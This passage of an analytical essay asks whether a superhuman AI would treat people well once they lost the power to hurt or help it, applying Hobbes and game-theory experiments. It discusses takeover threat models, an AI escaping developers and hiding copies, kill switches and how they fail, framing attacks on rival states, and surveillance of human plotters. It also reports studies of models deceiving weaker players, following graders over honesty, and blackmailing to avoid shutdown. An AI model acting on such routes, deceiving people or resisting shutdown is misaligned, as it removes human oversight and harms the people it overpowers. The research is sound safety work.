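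The differences in power between human groups were also far smaller than the difference between people and a superhuman agent. Cortés's men ate food that local people grew, and a stone from a sling could kill them. If whole peoples lost their land because of gaps of that size, a much larger one would presumably leave people with even less leverage.

Human motives may make history too pessimistic or too optimistic a guide to how a superhuman AI would treat people, and it is hard to tell which. Some conquerors were crueller than their interests required. General Sherman, who directed much of the war on the Plains, regarded the Indians as less than human, according to a biographer quoted by the Independent Institute. An AI that only wanted land would not need such contempt. But people have also shown mercy that an AI might lack. Britain, for example, paid for decades of naval patrols against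 the slave trade, though it had little to gain from them.

In 416 BC the Athenians ignored the Melians' warning and killed the men of Melos. When Sparta defeated Athens twelve years later, some of Sparta's allies wanted the city destroyed, but Sparta spared it. The Spartans said they would not enslave a city that had done so much for Greece against the Persians. They may also have wanted Athens as a counterweight to Thebes, an ally that was becoming a rival. A Hobbesian reasoner could act only on the second motive, and only if it had a rival that the defeated side could help counter.

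## What people can still withhold from AI or do to it

Sparta may have spared Athens because it expected to need the city later. Today's AI systems need people far more than Sparta needed Athens. They run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with electricity and water, and no existing system could keep running for long if everyone stopped working. Step 3 of the argument, that people could neither hurt nor help a sufficiently superior AI, therefore describes a possible future, not the situation in December 2026. How far off that future is depends on which jobs machines can take over and how much damage people could do to an AI that resisted them.

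### The work that keeps AI running

Some of this work depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands sells. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, and ASML's engineers install and maintain the machines in customers' plants. Both companies are chokepoints. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes how such chokepoints let a small group keep its leverage after most people have lost theirs. That leverage would not help the people in the valley unless the engineers took their side.

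Robots already carry silicon wafers around chip plants, while people install, adjust and repair the machines. People also build and maintain data centres. Construction takes thousands of workers, but the permanent staff is small and much of its work is replacing parts.

Losing some of these workers would affect an AI much sooner than losing others. In 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 148 chip faults and another 72 faults in the chips' memory. At that rate, even if every fault ruined a chip and nobody replaced any, about half the chips would still work after seven years. A strike by chip makers would therefore stop AI from growing long before it stopped AI from running. Most power stations would shut down within weeks or months without operators and fuel deliveries, and the data centres would soon follow. An AI that needed five years to build its own repair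 robots could therefore outlast a strike by chip makers, but not one that cut off power stations' operators and fuel. Solar panels and batteries need much less attention, so an AI that expected such a strike would have good reason to prefer them.

### What robots can do

General-purpose language models now control robots better than software designed to do so, but they are still slow and expensive. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the best of them fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing, or $230 an hour.

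Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, also measures progress by the odds that the leading system will outscore the best one of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. If the faster pace lasted another year, the top system would complete about nine in ten of the hardest tasks, taking three minutes and costing $12 for each. At the slower pace it would complete about a quarter.

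The faster pace is based on less than three months of results, and mostly on eight days in November, when two new models raised the top rating by 281 points. Every 400 points on Playground's scale multiplies the odds by ten, so those eight days account for a fivefold rise in the odds, out of a total rise of about ninefold. Playground thinks AI companies have begun training their models specifically to use robots. If so, part of the jump may not repeat.

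The results on precision tasks are more worrying for anyone who counts on AI needing human repairers. Progress was too small to measure in the year to August 2026, but the leader's odds then rose 21-fold in three months. A robot that does well on a benchmark may still be far from able to replace a failed transformer in the rain.

### Doing without people altogether

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* identifies two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work humans do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. If new tasks for people keep appearing, as some economists expect, that dependence might never end.

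One missing step is enough to break a supply chain. Suppose making a chip takes 1,000 steps and robots can do 990 of them. The AI can't make any chips without people until robots learn the last ten steps, and then it can make any number of chips. People's leverage might therefore stay high until quite late and then disappear quickly, just as the gut organism lost its mitochondria only after it had a substitute for the last thing they did. Counting the automated steps would give little warning of this. Stockpiles could end people's leverage sooner, since an AI with a ten-year supply of some part could go ten years without the people who make it.

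*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes an industrial base that could keep doubling in size without being limited by human labour. Robots would mine materials, build factories and power plants, and make the chips that train AI to control more robots. Growth would start fairly gradually because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots, but AI systems could design those robots and manage the people building them. The work would end these people's leverage, but they would be less likely to refuse it because the AI, or the company that owned it, would be paying them. A worker who refused would lose a good job without stopping the project.

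There are few estimates of when AI could survive without people, and they vary widely. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, robots run enough of the economy by 2030 for the AI to kill nearly everyone and keep operating. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) estimates that an AI moving its industry into space to reduce its exposure to people would need several decades to a century, even with much better robots. These estimates are compatible, because running factories on Earth is far easier than building them on the Moon. But neither is strong evidence about the date, since the first comes from a story meant to be plausible and the second is a rough engineering judgement.

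### Switching off an AI that has spread

People could also try to stop an AI directly. Companies can turn off individual servers, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that the strongest AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull". Companies are therefore experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents responsible and shut down the resources they use. OpenAI overhauled its system after AI agents escaped their controls and together compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

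Governments have poor options against an AI that has already escaped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, examines three things the United States could in theory do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world: set off an electromagnetic pulse with nuclear explosions in space, shut down the internet, or release specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue system. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable. The pulse might not disable the AI, but it would do enormous damage to everyone else and could start a nuclear war. The internet has too much redundancy for a shutdown to be fully effective, and the hunting tools are speculative and could themselves get out of control. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis, and considers prevention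 most important.

These conclusions apply to a late stage of the problem, because Vermeer assumes an AI that can survive without human maintainers, which no present system can do. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks these are probably essential to an overall strategy.

His argument about collateral damage also matters for bargaining. He says an electromagnetic pulse would make sense only if it hurt the AI's plans more than people's ability to survive and keep resisting. An AI that knew this could work out which threats people would carry out. Suppose people would lose 60 by shutting down the electricity grid, and doing so would certainly stop the AI. If the AI is about to take 100 from them, they will do it. If it is about to take only 30, they would lose more by shutting down the grid than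 by letting the AI take it, and an AI like Thompson's would ignore the threat unless it expected them to act in anger. Drastic measures may therefore deter an AI from exterminating people but not from taking the valley, or from taking one valley every few years.

Switching AI off also does people more harm as they come to rely on it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that shrewd AI agents will "enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids and financial systems, which would make people less able to deactivate them. This can happen even if the AI isn't scheming. If a hospital replaces half its staff with AI, switching the AI off will disrupt the hospital more than it would have before.

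Vermeer is more hopeful about safeguards that people set up in advance. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater object to the fatalism of people who treat a superintelligent AI as nearly omnipotent, since it would still have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Those limits are real, but they help only if they stop the AI from getting what it needs to win. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* suggests that it might not need much, since it could kill 1% of the world's population and frighten the rest into submission. To rule this out, people would have to secure nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, food, water, power plants and self-driving cars, while the AI would need only one of them.

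### Sabotage between states

Sabotage would be more effective before an AI escaped, while the project building it still depended on a few large data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter each other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that bids for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals would have a reason to intervene whether or not the state that built the superintelligence kept control of it, because a state in control could undermine its rivals' security and an uncontrolled AI could endanger every state.

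The proposal applies Hobbes's argument to the governments and companies that could build a superhuman AI, because his premise of rough equality still holds among them. Such an AI might have nothing to fear from people, but its potential builders can damage each other's data centres. Their roughly equal power to do so could prevent anyone from creating an AI that nobody could damage.

A threat like this works only if states can see what they are supposed to punish. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in 2025 that progress towards superintelligence is much harder to observe than the proposal requires. A decisive improvement might come from a better algorithm, which satellites could not detect. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack, but here it must strike before the AI is finished, on uncertain evidence, and risk a war over a project that might have failed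 anyway.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would passively let a rival turn a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so states should adopt measures that make the threats stabilising. This is a fair answer to critics who would prefer a world without such threats, but it is less effective against Arnold's objection, because a state cannot threaten a project it doesn't know about. The threat would also stop working once an AI had spread beyond the data centres that rivals could sabotage.

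### Killing something that has no single body

Hobbes's human beings are fragile, and their wisdom perishes with their bodies, but an AI's wisdom can survive the loss of one body because it lies in numerical weights that the AI can copy. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. Suppose people have a 90% chance of finding and destroying any given copy, independently of the others. Their chance of destroying every copy is about 35% if there are ten (0.9¹⁰) and about 0.5% if there are fifty.

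An AI might survive by copying itself, but a stored copy can do nothing without hardware to run it. Running one copy of a large model takes a server with about eight of the best chips, which costs a few hundred thousand dollars. Running a million copies at once, or training a better model, takes data centers that are among the largest buildings in the world, with power lines that anyone can see. Even if people could not destroy every copy of an AI, they might still be able to limit it to a few stolen servers.

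In the bargaining model, this would be a high cost of conflict for the AI, even if people had no chance of a final victory. The AI could lose nearly everything and still survive as a hidden copy. But it could also wait. The copy would not weaken with age as a defeated human enemy does, and if chips keep getting cheaper, it will be easier to run in ten years.

An AI would also be vulnerable early in its growth. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical AI that wants to keep its goals but is not yet strong enough to be safe from its developers. It could help build a stronger successor, but it would first have to work out, in secret, how to give a new AI the goals it intends, which its developers have not managed to do. The AI decides that this is too risky and escapes instead. With roughly human abilities and little hardware, it would then be in danger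 from people, much as Hobbes's strong man is in danger from his neighbours. This stage could last long enough for people to act if controlling successors is hard, but it might be over before they notice if an AI finds it easy.

### Plots and alliances

Secret machination works only while the plot stays secret. Hobbes imagined a ruler who could see through any plot his subjects made, and recent hacking tests suggest how an AI might come close. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on a simulated company network that its designers had hardened and left without any deliberate way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke into this network in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. Earlier in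 the year, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on an easier simulated network, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

The institute, part of the British government, had switched off the model's safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company with alert staff. It also doesn't show whether an AI could run the power stations whose computers it had entered. But an AI that could break into ordinary networks this cheaply could read a great deal of email and might well find the clerk who was planning to turn off the main switch.

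People could still plot against an AI in secret by meeting in a field and leaving their phones at home, but the need for secrecy limits how many can take part. If each conspirator independently has a 5% chance of giving the plot away, ten have about a 60% chance of keeping the secret and a hundred have less than a 1% chance. This makes secret machination hard to combine with confederacy, which needs many people. The more the AI can overhear, the smaller a successful plot has to be.

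Governments could openly agree to cut the power to rogue AI systems, and the agreement would work even if the AI knew about it, as long as it could not stop them. They would first have to agree on who had attacked them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. If an AI made its attack look like China's work, it could give the United States and China a reason to fight each other instead of the AI.

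People would also need to coordinate without help from the AI they were resisting or from another that might side with it, which is getting harder. OpenAI's new emergency system, as Axios describes it, uses an AI to monitor other AIs' reasoning, and the company aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases. There is good reason for this, since a human may be too slow to stop a fast-moving agent. But a human alliance that relies on AIs to keep watch is only as reliable as those AIs. An inexpensive precaution would be to make sure that some people can still run the electricity grid and talk to one another with every AI switched off.

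### How quickly the gap is growing

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks.

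Critics have found problems with the exact time horizons. The statistician Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At the present pace, a factor of 2.3 is a little over four months of progress, so whether the true horizon is 12 hours or 62 matters much less than whether the pace continues.

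A more serious criticism is that the tasks are too tidy. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. Forecasts based on METR's trend overstate the length of the tasks that models complete at work with 80% reliability, by a factor of 33 for OpenAI's models and 41 for Google's. If the forecast and actual lengths were both growing at METR's pace, a factor of 33 would put actual performance about 18 months behind the forecast, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. Models also do worse where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

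These figures don't measure whether an AI could sustain itself physically. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that could do seven weeks of programming might still need a person to change a pump. Longer time horizons could weaken people's leverage indirectly, because an AI that can do long software projects could design better robots and find more weaknesses in networks. But for some years, an AI could be far better than people at everything done on a computer and still be unable to keep running through a general strike.

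### Keeping the gap small

If the argument from rough equality fails when the gap becomes too large, one response is to limit the gap. Hibbard warned in *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence* (2011) that it could also open between people. If intelligence depends on how large a brain someone can afford, and wealth depends on intelligence, the rich will become more intelligent, which will make them richer still. Hibbard predicted that the most intelligent will speak languages that others can never learn, which will exclude most people from decisions about their society. Hobbes thought people could not make covenants with animals because animals don't understand our speech, and Hibbard's prediction would put most of humanity in much the same position as the animals.

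Hibbard considered superior intelligence in the hands of corruptible people the greatest threat. He expected politicians to support designs that prevent AI from taking control of all humans, but he also expected politics to favour teaming AI with the wealthy and powerful. An AI that always obeyed its owners would protect only them. The people in the valley would face a human conqueror who no longer needed soldiers or taxes, and the argument about the AI would also apply to him.

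In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". AI companies would agree on limits that could rise over time, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

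Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

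Perplexity is also a strange measure of how far AI exceeds people. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models of the time were better than humans at predicting the next word, and those models were no danger to anyone. Perplexity can be used to rank models, but not to find the point at which people lose their power to resist. For Hobbes, equal cleverness matters only because it helps people do equal things to each other. A limit based on his reasoning would restrict what AI controls. It might require, for example, that people operate the power stations, or that no group of AI systems run every step in making chips. Inspectors could check compliance with such rules more easily than they could measure a model's intelligence, but the rules would reduce companies' efficiency for as long as they applied, and whoever broke them first would gain an advantage.

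Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, would preserve human control without capping what AI can do. It requires the company's models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. If a model reliably followed this code, people could stop it however capable it became, which is more than a limit on perplexity would achieve. But if shutdown works only because the AI allows it, people have no leverage over an AI that changes its mind. A Hobbesian reasoner would accept shutdown only as long as refusing was more dangerous. For the rule to hold once refusing was safer, training would have to produce an AI that was not a Hobbesian reasoner.

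## How AI systems treat weaker parties in tests

Experiments can partly show whether today's AI systems are Hobbesian reasoners, which treat others well only as long as those others can hurt or help them. Researchers have tested language models in many of the games that economists use to study people, and a few have varied how much power one side holds.

### Sharing and haggling

In the dictator game, where the other player can do nothing about a bad offer, at least one model is more generous than people. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, 100 units of money to share with a stranger. It gave away 46.4% on average, while human dictators give about 28%.

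A Hobbesian reasoner would have given nothing, but the money was imaginary, so the model lost nothing by giving. Changing one word of the prompt also changed how much it gave, from 22.1% as a "selfish" decision-maker to 49.1% as a "generous" one.

Zhang and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside the model that differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Strengthening the generous pattern made the model share more in several other games, and strengthening the selfish one made it share less. In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4% of its money with a partner. This rose to 43.2% when the generous pattern was strengthened and fell to 2.8% when the selfish one was. These changes had little effect on its answers to reasoning puzzles. The model therefore seems to have a fairly general tendency to share, which anyone with access to its inner workings can strengthen or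 weaken.

Models instructed to drive a hard bargain take more from weaker ones. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products such as cars, houses and electronics. The buyer had a budget, and the seller knew the wholesale price. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, the buyer got an average discount of 6%. When it bought from the much weaker GPT-3.5, the discount was 17%, and the seller took in 14% less. Weak buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid only 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

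These results are better evidence of the models' skill than of their character. The prompts told buyers to get the lowest price and sellers to make the most profit, so a merciful agent would have disobeyed its user. Either side could also refuse a deal, and the weaker models lost money because they used that power badly.

A weaker model can do worse than stronger ones even if they don't target it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) describes a game based on diners who split a bill, where each gains by ordering something expensive at the others' expense. The players announce their plans before they order. A lone Llama model among four GPT models earned 0.82 a round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude models, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama seems to have treated the announcements as commitments and adjusted its choices to fit them. A lone Claude among GPT models earned exactly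 what they did, because both kept making the selfish choice. Llama lost because it cooperated with players who didn't cooperate in return, and the stronger models probably did nothing special to exploit it.

### When players can retaliate

If fear of punishment restrained these models, they should behave better when other players can punish them. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares games with and without punishment. People contributed about twelve tokens more in the final round when they could punish each other. Language models contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less when punishment was available, depending on the model's size.

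This result is weaker evidence against the Hobbesian view than it appears, because the models also punished the wrong players. They tended to punish the most conspicuous contributors, who did not punish back in the next round. A selfish player in such a group had no reason to contribute more, since doing so would not have protected it from punishment.

An experiment in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) fits Hobbes better. An agent retaliated when its opponent stopped cooperating, and cooperated again after the opponent backed down. It became less altruistic as fewer rounds remained, and stopped making sacrifices for its opponent when there was no future cooperation to protect. But Llama gave away nearly half its money as the dictator in a game played once, which also had no future rounds. Present models don't seem to follow a single rule across these games.

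### Bosses and kings

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied how much the strong player could take. Four copies of the same model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, the money left in the pool doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Players earn money both from what they take and from what stays in the pool. Taking an extra $3 earns a player 25 cents more that round and costs each of the other three 75 cents.

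In the first version, all four choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In the second, one of them is a "boss", who has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others have taken. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything left. The table shows how long the pool lasted on average.

| Model | Rounds with four equals | Rounds with a boss | Rounds with a king | What the king took in round one |
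|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 | $17.40 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 | $12.60 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | $28.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1 | $72.60 |

In the experiment that Borah adapted, people who played the king took $18.16 on average, in a game they played only once. Most of the models took more, although they had eleven more rounds to play. Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, and this made no real difference to their behavior, so those two were not just imitating stories about kings.

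As king, GPT-4o-mini showed neither care for the other players nor prudence. It emptied the pool at once, whereas a selfish but sensible king would have left enough for it to recover. All four players together earned $42, of which the king got about $25. Four equals earned $1,032, or $258 each, which is about ten times what the king got. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the king's choice, because in a separate quiz the same model picked a sustainable amount every time.

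GPT-4o and o3 came closer to what Hobbes would expect. In the runs that Borah shows in detail, their kings took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when a healthy pool no longer benefited them. Yet when people rated a sample of the reasons GPT-4o gave as king, they classed 90% as concerned with the group's welfare.

In another version, the king could also tell the peasants how much was in the pool. Across six models, the kings misstated the amount in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the peasants would take less.

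The experiment shows that some models take more when they can. It doesn't show whether a stronger threat from the peasants would have restrained them, because the peasants could punish the king only by emptying the pool themselves. All the models in the table are also much less capable than the best ones now available.

### Two early simulations built on Hobbes

Two older projects tried to reproduce Hobbes's whole account, from the war of all against all to the sovereign. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, a Harvard undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) argues that Hobbes's account of human nature fits AI agents well, including its premise of equality. Equality is a reasonable assumption for agents that run similar learning algorithms in the same game, but not for a superhuman agent and a human.

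Long's agents learned by trial and error in a "Civilization Game" modelled on the state of nature. Ordinary learners often fail to cooperate in such games, because attacking brings higher rewards in the short run. Long made the agents take account of how their opponents were learning, and let them vote to set up a sovereign that changed their rewards. With these additions the agents learned to cooperate, though Long had designed the institution that made cooperation rewarding. No human ruler has had the power to rewrite subjects' rewards as this sovereign can, but AI developers have something like it over their models.

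*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) simulated a society of nine agents, all copies of GPT-3.5, each with a little food and land. Every day an agent could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away. A robbery victim could fight back or submit. At first the agents often robbed each other, but in all four runs with the standard settings they ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before there was a common ruler to 4% afterwards, while farming and trade increased.

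Much of this followed from the rules. The prompts told agents to be self-interested, and no agent ever gave anything away. Submission was permanent, and an agent that submitted brought all its subordinates with it. Groups could therefore merge but never split, which made a single ruler very likely. Memory affected when agents submitted, which the rules left open. Agents that could remember more of their past fights tended to submit sooner, while those that remembered almost nothing took over 90 days on average to unite, and sometimes never did.

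Dai and colleagues also built Hobbes's premise of rough equality into their simulation. They kept the agents' strengths close together so that one agent could not dominate too early. An agent one standard deviation above average strength would beat an agent one standard deviation below only about 60% of the time, the same odds as Hoekstra's Alpha has against Gamma. The simulation cannot show how the agents would have treated each other if one had been certain to win.

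### Conduct that follows the grader

The party with the most direct power over a language model is often its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models do what the grader rewards or what their users and developers want. The two usually coincide, so the researchers had to separate them:

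1. They took a saved stage of a model's training and made two copies.
2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and similar documents, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences.
4. They put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

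The models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Late in the run, the copy that had learned the grader rewards finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time. The copy that had learned the grader rewards honesty broke it 9% of the time, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task done. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it had learned about the grader as training went on.

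Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Models from later stages sided more with the grader against users and developers. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over the run, so the models had not simply become more suggestible.

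Of the models in these studies, the late model comes closest to a Hobbesian reasoner. Like Hobbes's fool, it kept its word when it had learned that honesty was rewarded and mostly broke it otherwise. A thorough Hobbesian would also worry about OpenAI's leaders, who can delete a model whatever its score, but the late model largely ignored them. Its prudence seems to have been a narrow habit of doing whatever its grader rewards. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, which may change this.

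The researchers distinguish two kinds of reward-seeker. One wants approval for its own sake and might try to take control of the grading. The other wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and has no reason to please graders who can no longer affect what it wants. People who had lost control of an AI could not rely on either kind to behave well.

### Training a model to behave well

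Developers can also try to give a model better values. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this behavior out of older Claude models.

The obvious method, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas, only reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used a fairly small set of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. This reduced the rate to about 1%, although the AI in these conversations never has to resist temptation itself. The resulting model also did better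 on a broader check of its conduct than models trained on imitations of the test.

Anthropic's researchers also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Together, the stories and documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging after the o3 results. But Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models misbehaved, not whether they behaved well in order to please a grader, so their findings and the o3 results could both be true of the same model.

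If blackmail would have saved the AI in the story, an AI that wanted only to survive would have used it, so the trained models' restraint is some evidence of care, or at least of principle. The evidence is weaker if the models could tell that the story was a test, because blackmailing an imaginary engineer could have hurt them but not helped them.

Developers can't infer a model's values just from the examples of good behaviour it learned to imitate. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through the same training in good behaviour and still adopt different values, depending on documents they trained on beforehand. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence a model's values.

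Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some training carries over to new situations, but its tests were fairly close to the ones that prompted the work. Having power that nobody can resist would be a much larger change of context than any in those tests.

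### Telling care from prudence

Developers can retrain or switch off every system in these studies. A king in Borah's game controls the pool completely but has no power over the company running the experiment. Nobody has yet observed an AI with irresistible power, so good behaviour today could come from care or prudence.

More tests of the same kind would help little, because tests can expose a lack of care more easily than they can establish its presence. Suppose a caring AI passes a given test 99% of the time and a merely prudent one passes 98% of the time, and someone starts out thinking the two equally likely. Twenty passes in a row would raise the chance that the AI is caring to only 55%. From the same starting point, a single failure would make prudence twice as likely as care.

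Some models also recognise when researchers are testing them. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, so reading a model's written reasoning may help less in future. Anthropic's team is now working on ways to monitor what happens inside the model instead.

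The method of Højmark and colleagues could test more directly whether AI systems treat people well only because people can punish them. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which people can still punish AIs, and another on documents in which people have permanently lost that power. If the second copy treated people much worse, the model's good behaviour had depended on fear. If both behaved equally well, that would be better evidence of care than any result so far, provided the second copy really believed that nobody could stop it. That belief would be much harder to instil than a preference about quotation marks, and it would be false as long as researchers could run the test.
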